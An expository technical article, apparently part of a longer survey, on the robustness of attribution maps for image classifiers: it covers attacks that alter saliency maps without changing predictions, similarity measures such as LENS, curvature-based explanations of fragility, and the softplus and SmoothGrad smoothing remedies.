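# Robust explanations for image models by smoothing and regularisation, and whether they carry over to text

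## Attributions and how their robustness is measured

An attribution explains a single prediction by giving each feature of the input a score for its influence on that prediction. For an image classifier, the features are usually pixels, and the scores form a heat map over the image, often called a saliency map. For a text model, the features are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. People use attributions to check what evidence a model relies on. A doctor who receives the prediction "malignant" for a tissue image may want to know which region of the image led to it.

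A change to an image that is too small for a person to notice can rearrange the model's attribution heat map while the predicted class stays the same. Researchers have developed two kinds of remedy, mostly on images. Smoothing replaces an explanation, or the function it explains, with an average over nearby inputs or with a less sharply curved version. Regularisation changes how the model is trained so that its attributions vary less. It is not obvious that either remedy works for text models, because a word cannot change by a small amount the way a pixel can.

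### The main attribution methods

A classifier takes an input $x$ of $d$ numbers and returns a score for each class. It predicts the class with the highest score, and $f(x)$ is the score of that class. An attribution $A(x)$ is a list of $d$ numbers, one per feature. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) orders the common attribution methods from those that consider a tiny change to each feature to those that switch features off completely.

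The input gradient lies at the "tiny change" end. It is the rate at which the score changes as one feature moves:

$$A_i(x) = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

Integrated Gradients averages this rate along a straight line from a baseline $x^0$, for instance a black image, to the actual input, and multiplies the average by the distance the feature has travelled:

$$A_i(x) = (x_i - x_i^0)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x^0 + \alpha(x - x^0)\big)\,d\alpha$$

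Its scores add up to $f(x) - f(x^0)$, a property called completeness. A drawback is that a pixel equal to the baseline always scores zero, so with a black baseline the black pixels of a black camera get no credit for the prediction "camera".

Leave-one-out occlusion removes one feature at a time and records the drop in the score. Here $x_{\setminus i}$ is the input with feature $i$ set to a neutral value or filled in from its surroundings:

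$$A_i(x) = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i})$$

LIME switches many random combinations of features off and fits a simple linear model to the results. In the formula, $z'$ is a list of ones and zeros that records which features are on, $z$ is the corresponding input, and $\pi_x(z)$ gives more weight to inputs close to the original:

$$A(x) = \arg\min_{w} \sum_{z'} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - w^\top z'\big)^2, \quad \text{with at most } K \text{ non-zero weights}$$

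For images, the features in LIME are usually patches of similar neighbouring pixels. A related method, SHAP, averages the effect of removing a feature over all subsets of the other features.

Attention weights exist only in models with attention layers, such as the transformers behind modern language models. When such a layer updates one position in a text, it takes a weighted average over all tokens, with weights

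$$A_i(x) = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_i/\sqrt{m})}{\sum_j \exp(q \cdot k_j/\sqrt{m})}$$

where $q$ is a vector for the position, $k_i$ a vector for token $i$, and $m$ the length of both. If the three scaled products for a three-token text are 0, 1 and 2, the weights are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. They cost nothing extra, because the model computes them anyway, but they are the same whichever class one wants to explain.

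A small example shows how far the other methods can differ. Take $f(x) = 2x_1 + x_2x_3$ at the input $(1, 3, 1)$, with a baseline of zeros, so that the score is 5. The gradient is $(2, x_3, x_2)$, which is $(2, 1, 3)$ at this input. For Integrated Gradients, the gradient for $x_2$ grows evenly from 0 to 1 along the path, so its average is 0.5, and multiplying by the input value of 3 gives 1.5. The same steps give 1.5 for $x_3$, and the full attribution $(2, 1.5, 1.5)$ adds up to 5. Occlusion gives $(2, 3, 3)$, which adds up to 8, because removing either factor makes the whole product zero. An equally weighted LIME fit to all eight on/off combinations, with no limit on the number of weights, gives the weights $(2, 1.5, 1.5)$ and a constant term of −0.75. All four methods give a score of 2 to $x_1$, which enters the function linearly, but they do not all divide the product in the same way.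 The top-ranked feature also changes, from $x_3$ under the gradient to $x_1$ under Integrated Gradients.

### What makes an explanation robust

A robust explanation changes little under any small input change that leaves the prediction as it was. Formally, with $D$ as some distance between attributions, the quantity of interest is the worst case

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} D\big(A(x), A(x+\delta)\big) \quad \text{subject to } x+\delta \text{ having the same predicted class as } x$$

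The explanation is robust at $x$ if this maximum is small. The norm determines which changes $\delta$ count as small. Under the $L_\infty$ norm, no single pixel may change by more than $\varepsilon$. Under the $L_2$ norm, the limit applies to the Euclidean length of the whole change, so one pixel can change a lot if the others don't change.

In the example above, suppose the model predicts "positive" whenever $f(x)$ exceeds 4, and allow each feature to move by up to 0.1. The lowest score these shifts can produce is $2(0.9) + (2.9)(0.9) = 4.41$, so the prediction never changes. The gradient at the shifted input is $(2,\ 1+\delta_3,\ 3+\delta_2)$, which can move a Euclidean distance of at most $\sqrt{0.1^2 + 0.1^2}$, or about 0.14. All of this movement comes from the curvature that the product term gives the function, since the gradient of a linear function is constant.

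For a deep network, nobody can compute this maximum by hand, and searching for it yields only a lower bound because the search may miss a worse change. Yeh and colleagues introduced a common estimate, Max-Sensitivity, in 2019. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) computes it by drawing 50 random changes of size at most 0.1 and keeping the largest change in the attribution, whether or not the class stays the same. An upper bound requires some knowledge of the function. If the attribution has a Lipschitz constant $L$, meaning it never changes by more than $L$ times the change in the input, then its Max-Sensitivity at radius $r$ is at most $Lr$. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) makes this connection in its taxonomy of the field.

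Robustness of explanations is easily confused with robustness of predictions and with stability under random noise. A prediction is robust if the predicted class stays the same for every allowed change to the input, even if the explanation changes. Stability under random noise concerns a typical change, while the definition above concerns the worst allowed one. An explanation can stay nearly the same under thousands of random changes and still change a lot under one found by deliberate search.

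### Comparing two maps

The definition does not specify $D$, and the measured robustness depends heavily on which $D$ is chosen. For example, a strip of five pixels might have the attribution $(2, 9, 5, 1, 0)$ before a perturbation and $(0, 2, 9, 5, 1)$ after it. The pattern is the same but has moved one pixel to the right.

- Top-$k$ intersection is the share of the $k$ highest-scoring pixels that the two maps have in common. For $k=2$ these are pixels 2 and 3 before and pixels 3 and 4 after, so the overlap is 0.5.
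- Spearman correlation compares the ranks of all pixels. The ranks are $(3, 1, 2, 4, 5)$ and $(5, 3, 1, 2, 4)$, the squared differences add up to 14, and the correlation is $1 - 6 \cdot 14/(5 \cdot 24) = 0.3$.
- Kendall correlation compares pairs. Of the ten pairs of pixels, six keep their order and four reverse it, which gives $(6-4)/10 = 0.2$.
- Cosine similarity uses the scores themselves. The product of the two maps is 68 and each has a squared length of 111, so the similarity is $68/111 = 0.61$.

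Both correlations run from −1 to 1, with 0 for unrelated rankings. Unrelated maps, however, share some top pixels by chance, 40% on average in this strip. Papers also define the measures differently. *Certified $\ell_2$ Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (2024) describes Kendall correlation as the proportion of pairs in the same order, which would be 0.6 here instead of 0.2. In *Robust Attribution Regularization* (2019), Chen, Wu and colleagues preferred Kendall to Spearman because Spearman was often too high on two of their data sets, given how different the maps looked.

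### The experiment that started the field

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, posed and tackled the worst-case problem in the form given above. They took 512 ImageNet photographs that SqueezeNet, a small pretrained network, classified correctly. They computed maps with the input gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, which passes credit backwards through the network's layers. They let each pixel change by at most 8 steps on the 0 to 255 brightness scale.

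Their attack takes up to 300 small steps, each changing every pixel in the direction that most alters the map. It returns the image whose map changed most, among those the network still gives the original label. One version lowers the scores of the pixels that ranked highest at first. Another moves the map's centre of mass as far as possible. Finding these directions requires the gradient of a gradient, which is zero in piecewise linear networks, so they computed the steps on a smoothed copy of the network and then applied the result to the original.

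When Ghorbani and colleagues added random noise, raising or lowering every pixel by 8 steps, the maps before and after shared on average fewer than 30% of their top 1,000 pixels for all three methods. The attacks lowered both the overlap and the rank correlation much further, and changes of only 2 steps altered the maps significantly. Integrated Gradients was the most robust of the three methods. In a targeted attack, Ghorbani and colleagues moved the map's focus from a correctly classified trailer truck to a cloud above it.

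Ghorbani and colleagues plotted these drops as curves. Chen and colleagues later ran the attack against Integrated Gradients on ordinarily trained networks for four smaller data sets and tabulated the results. Kamath, Mittal and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions*, measured the effect of random noise on networks of the same design. The table compares the two sets of results. Overlap is for the top 100 pixels, or the top 1,000 for Flower.

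| Data set | Overlap, noise | Overlap, attack | Kendall, noise | Kendall, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 75% | 47% | 0.43 | 0.18 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 54% | 39% | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 82% | 54% | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| Flower | 82% | 8% | 0.83 | 0.50 |

On Flower, the attack changes attributions far more than noise does. The top 1,000 pixels make up about 6% of a 128-by-128 image, so the 8% overlap under attack is hardly better than chance, although the rankings of all the pixels still agree moderately. The difference between attack and noise is much smaller on Fashion-MNIST. The size of the allowed perturbation also varies by dataset. On MNIST, each pixel may change by 0.3 of the full brightness range, which a person can easily see.

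The same experiments show that robust explanations and robust predictions are only loosely related. Chen and colleagues also tested adversarial training, in which a network is trained on images perturbed to mislead it. On Fashion-MNIST, this raised accuracy under attack from 0.01% to 73% but raised the overlap of the maps only from 39% to 46%. On ImageNet, Kamath and colleagues found that adversarial training lowered the overlap under random noise from 0.26 to 0.19 for Integrated Gradients but raised it from 0.29 to 0.56 for DeepLIFT.

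An attribution map can be fragile and still be correct. Ghorbani and colleagues pointed out that the gradient correctly measures the network's sensitivity at both the original and the perturbed image, and that the network itself behaves differently at the two points. This makes it hard to compare attribution methods by attacking them. *Rethinking Robustness* (2025) argues that a score obtained through an attack depends on the model's adversarial robustness, so it instead measures stability over inputs that the model treats as similar.

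### When a map shifts by a few pixels

A person would call the two maps in the five-pixel strip nearly identical, yet their overlap is 0.5 and their Kendall correlation 0.2. Kamath and colleagues argue that this weakness in the usual measures has made attributions look more fragile than they are. Ghorbani and colleagues had already noticed that random noise left the overall shape of their maps largely intact and disturbed only local pockets. They also found that the displacement of the centre of mass, which is one pixel in the strip, matched the visible change better than overlap or rank correlation did.

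Kamath and colleagues propose to count a top pixel as preserved if it lies near a top pixel of the other map. With $S_k$ and $T_k$ as the top pixels before and after, and $N_w$ as the set of all pixels within $w$ rows and columns of a given set, their measure, LENS, is

$$\frac{|N_w(S_k) \cap T_k|}{k} \quad \text{or} \quad \frac{|S_k \cap N_w(T_k)|}{k}$$

depending on which map gets the margin. In the strip, a margin of one pixel raises the overlap from 0.5 to 1. For the rank correlations they first average each map over the same small windows. That helped on their data sets, but it does nothing for the strip, where the averaged maps have the same rankings as before and the Kendall correlation stays at 0.2.

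Allowing a margin raises the reported scores substantially. For one attacked flower image, the plain overlap was 0.14. A one-pixel margin raised it to 0.25 or 0.37, depending on the direction of the count, and a two-pixel margin raised it to 0.40 or 0.62. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, attacked maps that shared around 40% of their top pixels scored above 90% with a one-pixel margin. On ImageNet under random noise, a three-pixel margin raised the Integrated Gradients score for ResNet50, a larger network, from 0.26 to 0.71.

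They also suggest spreading out the top pixels by repeatedly picking the highest-scoring pixel left and blocking its neighbours. Combined with a margin of two, this raised the value for the flower image from 0.14 to 0.95.

Part of this rise is due to geometry. Kamath and colleagues prove that widening the margin never lowers the score, and with a margin of three, each top pixel covers a square of 49 pixels. If 1,000 top pixels were scattered at random over a 227-by-227 ImageNet image, their squares would cover about 60% of it. Two unrelated maps would therefore score about 0.6, against 0.02 for the plain overlap. Real maps are more clustered, which lowers the chance level, but 0.71 is much less impressive when compared with 0.6. The figure of 0.95 is even weaker evidence, because 1,000 squares of 25 pixels have a larger total area than the whole flower image. LENS corrects a real fault, but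 its scores need to be compared with those of unrelated maps before they can count as evidence of robustness.

Kamath and colleagues also asked people to compare maps of flower images before and after a perturbation, and report that 70% of the answers agreed with LENS and 30% with top-$k$ intersection. The scoring favoured LENS, because only a preference for the original map counted for top-$k$ intersection, while LENS was credited both when people preferred the perturbed map and when they said that the maps differed but both related to the image. Someone who picked one of the two maps at random would have agreed with LENS half the time.

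The high LENS scores also don't rule out a stronger attack. Kamath and colleagues rebuilt the attack to lower the LENS score itself, but it became weaker by both measures. They took this as a sign that such attacks need fundamentally different ideas.

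## Why explanations of image models are fragile

The attacks of Ghorbani and colleagues succeed because the gradient of a deep network can point in quite different directions at two images that look the same. The rate at which the gradient changes as the input moves is the network's curvature, and the matrix of second derivatives, the Hessian $H$, measures it. For a small input change $\delta$,

$$\nabla f(x+\delta) - \nabla f(x) \approx H\delta$$

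A linear model has $H = 0$, so no attack can alter its gradient map. In any other model, the gradient changes most when $\delta$ points along the eigenvector of $H$ whose eigenvalue $\lambda$ is largest in absolute value. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues, 2020) states that, to first order, an input change of length $r$ moves the gradient by at most $r|\lambda|$.

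The score itself can stay almost still during such a step. Its change is

$$f(x+\delta) - f(x) \approx \nabla f(x)\cdot\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\delta$$

If the eigenvector is perpendicular to the gradient, the first-order term is zero. A step of length $r$ along the eigenvector then changes the score by $\lambda r^2/2$ and the gradient by $\lambda r$, so for small $r$ the score changes far less than the gradient.

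At the point $(1, 0)$, the function $f(x) = x_1 + 50x_2^2$ has a score of 1 and a gradient of $(1, 0)$, so $x_2$ gets no credit. At $(0.98, 0.02)$, the score is still $0.98 + 50 \cdot 0.0004 = 1$, but the gradient is $(1, 2)$, so $x_2$ counts for twice as much as $x_1$. The gradient changes this much because the Hessian's only non-zero entry, 100, is large. With 0.5 in place of 50, the same step would only have changed the gradient to $(1, 0.02)$.

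Ghorbani and colleagues add that images are especially vulnerable because they have so many pixels. Suppose a single unit applies a curved function to a weighted sum $w \cdot x$, where the weight vector $w$ has length 1. If all the weights are equally large, an attacker who moves each of the $d$ inputs by $\varepsilon$, up or down to match the sign of its weight, changes the sum by $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$. A 227-by-227 colour image has 154,587 inputs, so a step of 0.01 per input changes the sum by 3.9. Random steps of the same size mostly cancel and change it by about 0.01. This helps explain why a deliberate attack does so much more damage than noise, and it fits Ghorbani and colleagues' finding that small CIFAR-10 images were harder to attack than ImageNet photographs.

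The single unit's gradient is always a multiple of $w$, so an attack can change the gradient's length but not the relative scores of the pixels. The step that changes this length fastest also changes the prediction fastest. In larger networks, however, the two directions differ. Ghorbani and colleagues measured the angle between the direction that most changes the explanation and the one that most changes the prediction on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, and concluded that the two can be orthogonal. An attack could therefore change the explanation without changing the prediction.

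### Jumps in ReLU networks

Most of the image networks in these experiments use the ReLU activation, which outputs $\max(0, z)$ for an input $z$. Its slope is 0 below zero and 1 above, so a network made of linear layers and ReLU units is exactly linear between the kinks where units switch on or off. The network's gradient changes only in jumps, when a step crosses one of these kinks. Its Hessian is zero at almost every image, so the formula $H\delta$ misses the jumps and predicts no change in the gradient. Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019), in *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*, call the derivatives of such networks "inherently unstable" and compute a region around each input in which the linear approximation provably holds.

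Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate the jumps with two units:

$$g(x) = \mathrm{relu}\!\left(\frac{x_1+x_2}{\sqrt2}\right) + \mathrm{relu}\!\left(\frac{x_1-x_2}{\sqrt2}\right)$$

At $(1, 0.99)$ both units are on, the score is 1.41 and the gradient is $(1.41, 0)$. At $(0.99, 1.01)$ the second unit is off. The score is still 1.41, but the gradient is $(0.71, 0.71)$, so the second feature, which had no influence at the first point, now has as much as the first feature. The Hessian is zero at both points, even though the gradient differs between them. To apply the curvature argument here, Dombrowski and colleagues treat the second derivative of ReLU as an infinitely narrow spike of area 1 at the kink. Adding up the spikes along the path gives the correct change in the gradient.

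The Hessian of a ReLU network's raw class score is zero, which is also why attackers search on a smooth copy of the network. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour, 2026) explains the logarithm of the class probability instead. The step that turns scores into probabilities is curved, so the second derivatives are not zero even in a ReLU network, and attackers can search on the network itself.

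### The geometry of constant output

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, proved the link to curvature. All images with the same score form a surface in the space of pixels, much as all points at one altitude form a contour line on a map. The gradient is perpendicular to this surface at every point. An attacker who must keep the score constant can only move along the surface, so the gradient changes direction as fast as the surface curves.

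Let $n(x)$ be the gradient scaled to length 1, which leaves the relative scores of the pixels as they were. For two nearby points $p$ and $p_0$ on the surface, Dombrowski and colleagues prove that

$$\|n(p) - n(p_0)\| \le |\lambda_{\max}|\; d_g(p, p_0) \le \beta C\; d_g(p, p_0)$$

Here $\lambda_{\max}$ is the sharpest bend of the surface in the neighbourhood, and $d_g$ is the length of the shortest path along the surface between the two points. That path can be much longer than the straight line, so two images can be close in pixel values and still have very different explanations. The theorem applies to networks with softplus, a rounded version of ReLU whose corner gets sharper as the parameter $\beta$ increases. The constant $C$ grows with the weights and shrinks as the gradient gets longer. The proof bounds the Hessian by $\beta$ times products of weight norms, divides by the smallest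 gradient length to bound the bend, and then adds up the bend along the path.

The bound correctly shows what makes an explanation fragile, but it is very loose. In the example $x_1 + 50x_2^2$, the surface is a parabola with a maximum curvature of 100, and the path from $(1, 0)$ to $(0.98, 0.02)$ has length 0.0296. The bound is therefore 2.96, while the scaled gradients differ by 1.05. Because scaled gradients have length 1, they can never differ by more than 2, so the bound rules nothing out even in this simple example. The bound is far looser for deep networks. With six layers whose weight norms are all 30, the largest term in the bound on the Hessian exceeds $10^{17}$. Dombrowski and colleagues later estimated the actual norm of the Hessian at about 500 for a six-layer network with an average weight norm of 30.

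### Steering an explanation to a chosen target

The attack in the 2019 paper reproduces an entire map of the attacker's choice. Let $A^t$ be the target map and $F(x)$ the list of all class scores. Starting from an image $x$, the attack searches for an image $x'$ that minimises

$$\|A(x') - A^t\|^2 + \gamma\,\|F(x') - F(x)\|^2$$

The first term pulls the explanation towards the target. The second term, weighted by $\gamma$, keeps all the class scores close to their original values, which is stricter than the earlier attacks' requirement that the label stay the same. Like Ghorbani and colleagues, Dombrowski and colleagues ran the search on a copy of the network with softplus activations.

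One experiment tested six explanation methods on a VGG-16 network trained on ImageNet. The methods included the gradient, Integrated Gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which distributes the output score backwards through the layers. For each method, the researchers drew 100 pairs of images, used the explanation of one image as the target and altered the other image so that its explanation would match it. In one example, a picture of a dog received the explanation of a picture of a cat. In another, the target was an image of a sentence stating that the explanation had been manipulated, and the sentence became legible in the heat map.

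The network assigned every altered image its original class, and the median change in its output was around 0.001. The maps closely resembled their targets for all six methods, and the alterations were hard to see. Dombrowski and colleagues obtained comparable results on three other networks, AlexNet, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121. Their theorem covers only the gradient map. The same attack also worked on LRP, which suggests that curvature matters for LRP too, but they did not prove this.

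### Replacing ReLU with softplus

Since the bound is proportional to $\beta$, Dombrowski and colleagues proposed to compute the explanation on a copy of the network in which softplus replaces ReLU:

$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\big(1 + e^{\beta z}\big)$$

The weights stay the same, and the original network still makes the prediction. The slope of softplus rises from 0 to 1, going from 0.1 to 0.9 over an interval of width $4.4/\beta$. Its second derivative is at most $\beta/4$. A large $\beta$ therefore makes softplus nearly a ReLU, while $\beta = 1$ spreads the change in slope over more than four units of input.

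The table illustrates the effect with the two-unit function's gradient at the two earlier points, which lie on either side of a kink.

| Activation | Gradient at (1, 0.99) | Gradient at (0.99, 1.01) | Turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | (1.41, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) | 45° |
| Softplus, β = 100 | (1.18, 0.23) | (0.85, 0.57) | 23° |
| Softplus, β = 10 | (1.07, 0.34) | (1.04, 0.38) | 2.4° |
| Softplus, β = 1 | (0.92, 0.21) | (0.92, 0.22) | 0.3° |

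Dombrowski and colleagues found that a $\beta$ of about 1 worked well on real networks. For all six methods, as they lowered $\beta$, the map of a manipulated image stopped resembling the attacker's target and again resembled the original explanation. They proved that, for a one-layer network, the procedure gives the same result as averaging the gradient over many noisy copies of the image. The procedure needs only one forward and one backward pass.

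An attacker who knows about the defence can target the smoothed map directly. Dombrowski and colleagues tried this with $\beta = 0.8$, again on 100 images per method. The attacked maps were clearly further from their targets than without smoothing, though the changes to the images were similarly or slightly more visible. The researchers show this gain in scatter plots and report no average. Part of the gain may come from a weaker search, since five of their six attacks on unsmoothed maps ran for 1,500 steps, whereas five of the six on smoothed maps ran for 500 or fewer. Attacks on a smoother function may need fewer steps, but the paper does not show whether longer ones would have succeeded.

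### Training with softplus

In their follow-up, Dombrowski and colleagues applied the remedy during training instead, so that the network that makes the prediction is itself smooth. They combined softplus with weight decay, which keeps the weights small, and a penalty on the Hessian. They tested this on a small convolutional network for CIFAR-10 by adding Gaussian noise to each test image and correlating the explanation maps before and after. Together, the three changes raised the correlation from 0.32 to 0.73 for gradient maps, from 0.53 to 0.82 for Integrated Gradients, and from 0.91 to 0.98 for LRP, which was already stable under noise.

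Softplus contributed little to this gain at $\beta = 10$, the setting they used. Weight decay alone brought the correlation to 0.45, adding softplus raised it to 0.49, and the Hessian penalty accounted for the rest of the gain. The next table shows the effect of softplus alone.

| Activation | Test accuracy | Average Hessian norm | Correlation of maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 85.8% | – | 0.32 |
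| Softplus, β = 10 | 85.6% | 504 | 0.34 |
| Softplus, β = 5 | 85.6% | 281 | 0.39 |
| Softplus, β = 1 | 85.6% | 59 | 0.61 |
| Softplus, β = 0.5 | 84.5% | 39 | 0.67 |

Smoothing thus has a real effect once $\beta$ is around 1, and it left accuracy almost unchanged in this series. Accuracy fell more when smoothing was combined with weight decay, from 88.6% with ReLU to 86.8% with $\beta = 1$. All of these figures are for random noise. There was no search for a worst case, so the results don't establish robustness to an attack, even though the paper calls the noisy images "adversarially perturbed".

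A small $\beta$ in the softplus activation does not guarantee a smooth network. Since $\mathrm{softplus}_1(z) = 10\,\mathrm{softplus}_{10}(z/10)$, a network with $\beta = 10$ can compute exactly the same function as one with $\beta = 1$ if its weights and biases are rescaled to compensate. Dombrowski and colleagues checked whether training led to such rescaling and found that it did not. The average weight norm was 30.0 at $\beta = 10$ and 27.8 at $\beta = 1$.

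In the table, the maps become more stable as the Hessian norm falls, which supports the curvature account. Other networks in the same study fit less well. One with strong weight decay had a Hessian norm of 5.4 and a correlation of 0.66, while one with a Hessian penalty and no weight decay had a larger norm, 8.5, but a higher correlation, 0.84. A likely reason is that weight decay shrinks the gradient along with the Hessian. Multiplying a function by 10, for example, multiplies both by 10 but leaves the relative scores of the pixels unchanged. *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2022) therefore divides the Hessian norm by the length of the gradient. The 2019 theorem does this implicitly, because it uses the curvature of the surface, which is the second derivative relative to the gradient.

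Curvature does not explain why training produces gradients that change direction so easily. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) offers a complementary account, based on the idea that real images fill only a thin surface within the space of all possible pixel values. A function defined only on that surface can be extended to the whole space with any slope in the perpendicular directions. If every training image had $x_2 = 0$, for example, the data could not distinguish $x_1$ from $x_1 + 50x_2^2$. The paper uses this freedom to manipulate the model rather than the input, so it does not test attribution attacks, but it suggests why accurate predictions constrain the gradient so little.

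### What the smoothed map explains

When softplus replaces ReLU only for the explanation, the map is computed from a different function from the one that made the prediction. In the two-unit example with $\beta = 1$, the ReLU function's sensitivity to $x_2$ is 0 at the first point and 0.71 at the second. The smoothed score of $x_2$ is stable, at about 0.21 for both points, because it doesn't reflect this difference.

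Replacing ReLU with softplus can greatly change the output of a deep network. At zero, ReLU outputs 0 but softplus outputs $\log 2/\beta$. Srinivas and colleagues show that this error accumulates, so that $n$ softplus functions in a row turn an input of zero into $\log(n+1)/\beta$, which is 2.8 for $n = 15$ and $\beta = 1$. In 2026, Mehrpanah and colleagues found that swapping softplus into a trained ResNet-50 lowered its accuracy on ten classes from 77% to 10%, no better than guessing. Someone who used the softplus copy only for explanations could see a correct prediction from the ReLU network next to a map that explains the failed copy.

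Srinivas and colleagues remove the offset by subtracting $\log 2/\beta$. Their centred softplus tends to the straight line $z/2$ as $\beta$ approaches zero. A network of linear layers and these units would then be linear, with the same gradient for every image. Its explanations would be perfectly robust but would contain no information about the particular image. Gradient maps change well before that limit. In the 2019 paper, Dombrowski and colleagues noticed that at small $\beta$ they start to look like the maps of LRP and similar methods.

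Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, call a smoothed copy of a network a surrogate and measure an "explanation gap" between its map and the original network's. They compare only how much fine detail the two maps contain, so the measure would miss a difference such as a sideways shift. They also argue that gradient maps look grainy mostly because the network relies on fine detail, not because of noise. When they trained networks with a smoothed ReLU from the start, on Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a subset of ImageNet, smoother activations gave less grainy gradient maps. These maps need no surrogate because they come from the network that makes the prediction.

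### Activations in transformers

Transformers have less to smooth, because vision transformers and the text encoder BERT normally use GELU, an activation with no kink. Its second derivative peaks at about 0.8, the same as for softplus with $\beta = 3.2$. In the CIFAR-10 network, the gain from softplus was small at $\beta = 5$ and large at $\beta = 1$, so a smoother activation than GELU might still help. But the comparison is rough, because the effect of $\beta$ depends on the scale of the weights.

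Much of a transformer's curvature also comes from its attention layers. An attention layer multiplies vectors that all depend on the input and passes some of the products through an exponential function, so it would be curved even if every activation in the model were linear. Dombrowski and colleagues derive their Hessian bound for fully connected networks, and Srinivas and colleagues leave self-attention out of their analysis. Mehrpanah and colleagues consider the benefit of smoother activations in vision transformers unclear. They tried softplus in one, but compared it with a ReLU version of the transformer, so the experiment does not measure what softplus would add to a model that already uses GELU.

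## Averaging explanations over random noise

Softplus makes gradient maps more stable by changing the network's activations. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, proposed a method that leaves the network as it is and averages its gradient over noisy copies of the image. The method has four steps:

1. Choose a noise level $\sigma$, usually 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values.
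2. Make $n$ copies of the image, usually about 50, and add an independent Gaussian random number with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value.
3. Compute the gradient of the same class score at each copy.
4. Average the $n$ gradients pixel by pixel.

If $\varepsilon_j$ is the noise in copy $j$, the resulting attribution is

$$\hat{A}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \nabla f(x + \varepsilon_j), \qquad \varepsilon_j \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

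Smilkov and colleagues wanted to make gradient maps cleaner rather than more robust. Plain gradient maps of photographs look grainy, with bright pixels scattered over the background. The team suspected that the grain came from derivatives that fluctuate meaninglessly with tiny changes to the image. They moved in a straight line from one image to a slightly noisy copy that looked the same to a person. The network classified every image along the way correctly, but the derivatives for a single pixel changed sharply. The team also mentioned that the scattered pixels may really matter to the network, in which case averaging would remove correct information.

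They judged the maps by eye because they considered quantitative evaluation of such maps an unsolved problem. They inspected 200 random images and found the SmoothGrad maps consistently more coherent than plain gradient or Integrated Gradients maps, especially for objects on a uniform background. Averaging also improved the look of Integrated Gradients maps, and training the network on noisy images improved the maps further. They did not test any of the maps against attacks, so the paper did not show whether averaging makes explanations robust.

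### The gradient of a blurred function

The average gradient under Gaussian noise is the exact gradient of a different function. Let $p$ be the density of the noise, and let $f_\sigma$ be the blurred function, whose value at each image is the average score of its noisy copies:

$$f_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}[f(x+\varepsilon)] = \int f(x+\varepsilon)\,p(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon$$

Only $f$ depends on $x$ inside the integral, so differentiating both sides gives

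$$\nabla f_\sigma(x) = \int \nabla f(x+\varepsilon)\,p(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon = \mathbb{E}[\nabla f(x+\varepsilon)]$$

This step is valid if the length of the gradient is bounded. The kinks of a ReLU network don't invalidate it, because a noisy copy lands on a kink with probability zero. Zhou, Ma and colleagues build a general theory on this identity in *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (2024), and prove that the sample average converges to the exact average as $n$ grows. Other noise distributions give other methods, such as the Uniform Gradient of Wang and colleagues.

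With enough samples, a SmoothGrad map is therefore an accurate gradient of $f_\sigma$, but the model made its prediction with $f$. The blurred function $f_\sigma$ is a surrogate in the sense of Mehrpanah and colleagues, and wider noise can move it further from $f$. For example, for a single ReLU with input 0, $f$ is 0 and $f_\sigma$ is about $0.4\sigma$.

The identity also depends on keeping the signs of the gradients. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that a variant that averages their absolute values does not compute the gradient of any smoothed model. For example, $f(x) = |x|$ has slope −1 to the left of zero and 1 to the right. Around zero, the signed slopes average to 0, which is the correct slope at the flat bottom of the smoothed curve, but their absolute values average to 1.

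### How fast the averaged map can move

The slope of a single ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. The averaged slope is the probability that the noisy input is positive, $\Phi(x/\sigma)$. Here $\Phi(u)$ is the probability that a standard normal number falls below $u$. With $\sigma = 0.1$, the averaged slope rises only from $\Phi(-0.1) = 0.46$ at $x = -0.01$ to $\Phi(0.1) = 0.54$ at $x = 0.01$, while the plain slope changes by 1. For the two-unit function whose gradient turned by 45° between $(1, 0.99)$ and $(0.99, 1.01)$, the same noise reduces the turn to 3.9°. Softplus has a similar effect on a single unit, and when $\beta$ is about 16, its slope rises as fast at zero as the averaged slope does.

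A general bound follows if the gradient of $f$ is never longer than some $L$. The averaged gradient at $x$ weights the gradient at every point $t$ by a Gaussian density $p_x(t)$ centred on $x$. For a second input $y$ at distance $r$,

$$\|\nabla f_\sigma(x) - \nabla f_\sigma(y)\| = \left\|\int \nabla f(t)\,\big(p_x(t) - p_y(t)\big)\,dt\right\| \le L \int |p_x(t) - p_y(t)|\,dt$$

The two densities are equal halfway between their centres. Each has probability $\Phi(r/2\sigma)$ on its own side of that midpoint and $1 - \Phi(r/2\sigma)$ on the other, so the last integral is $4\big(\Phi(r/2\sigma) - \tfrac12\big)$. Since the slope of $\Phi$ is at most $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$,

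$$\|\nabla f_\sigma(x) - \nabla f_\sigma(y)\| \le 4L \cdot \frac{r}{2\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}} = \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\frac{L}{\sigma}\; r$$

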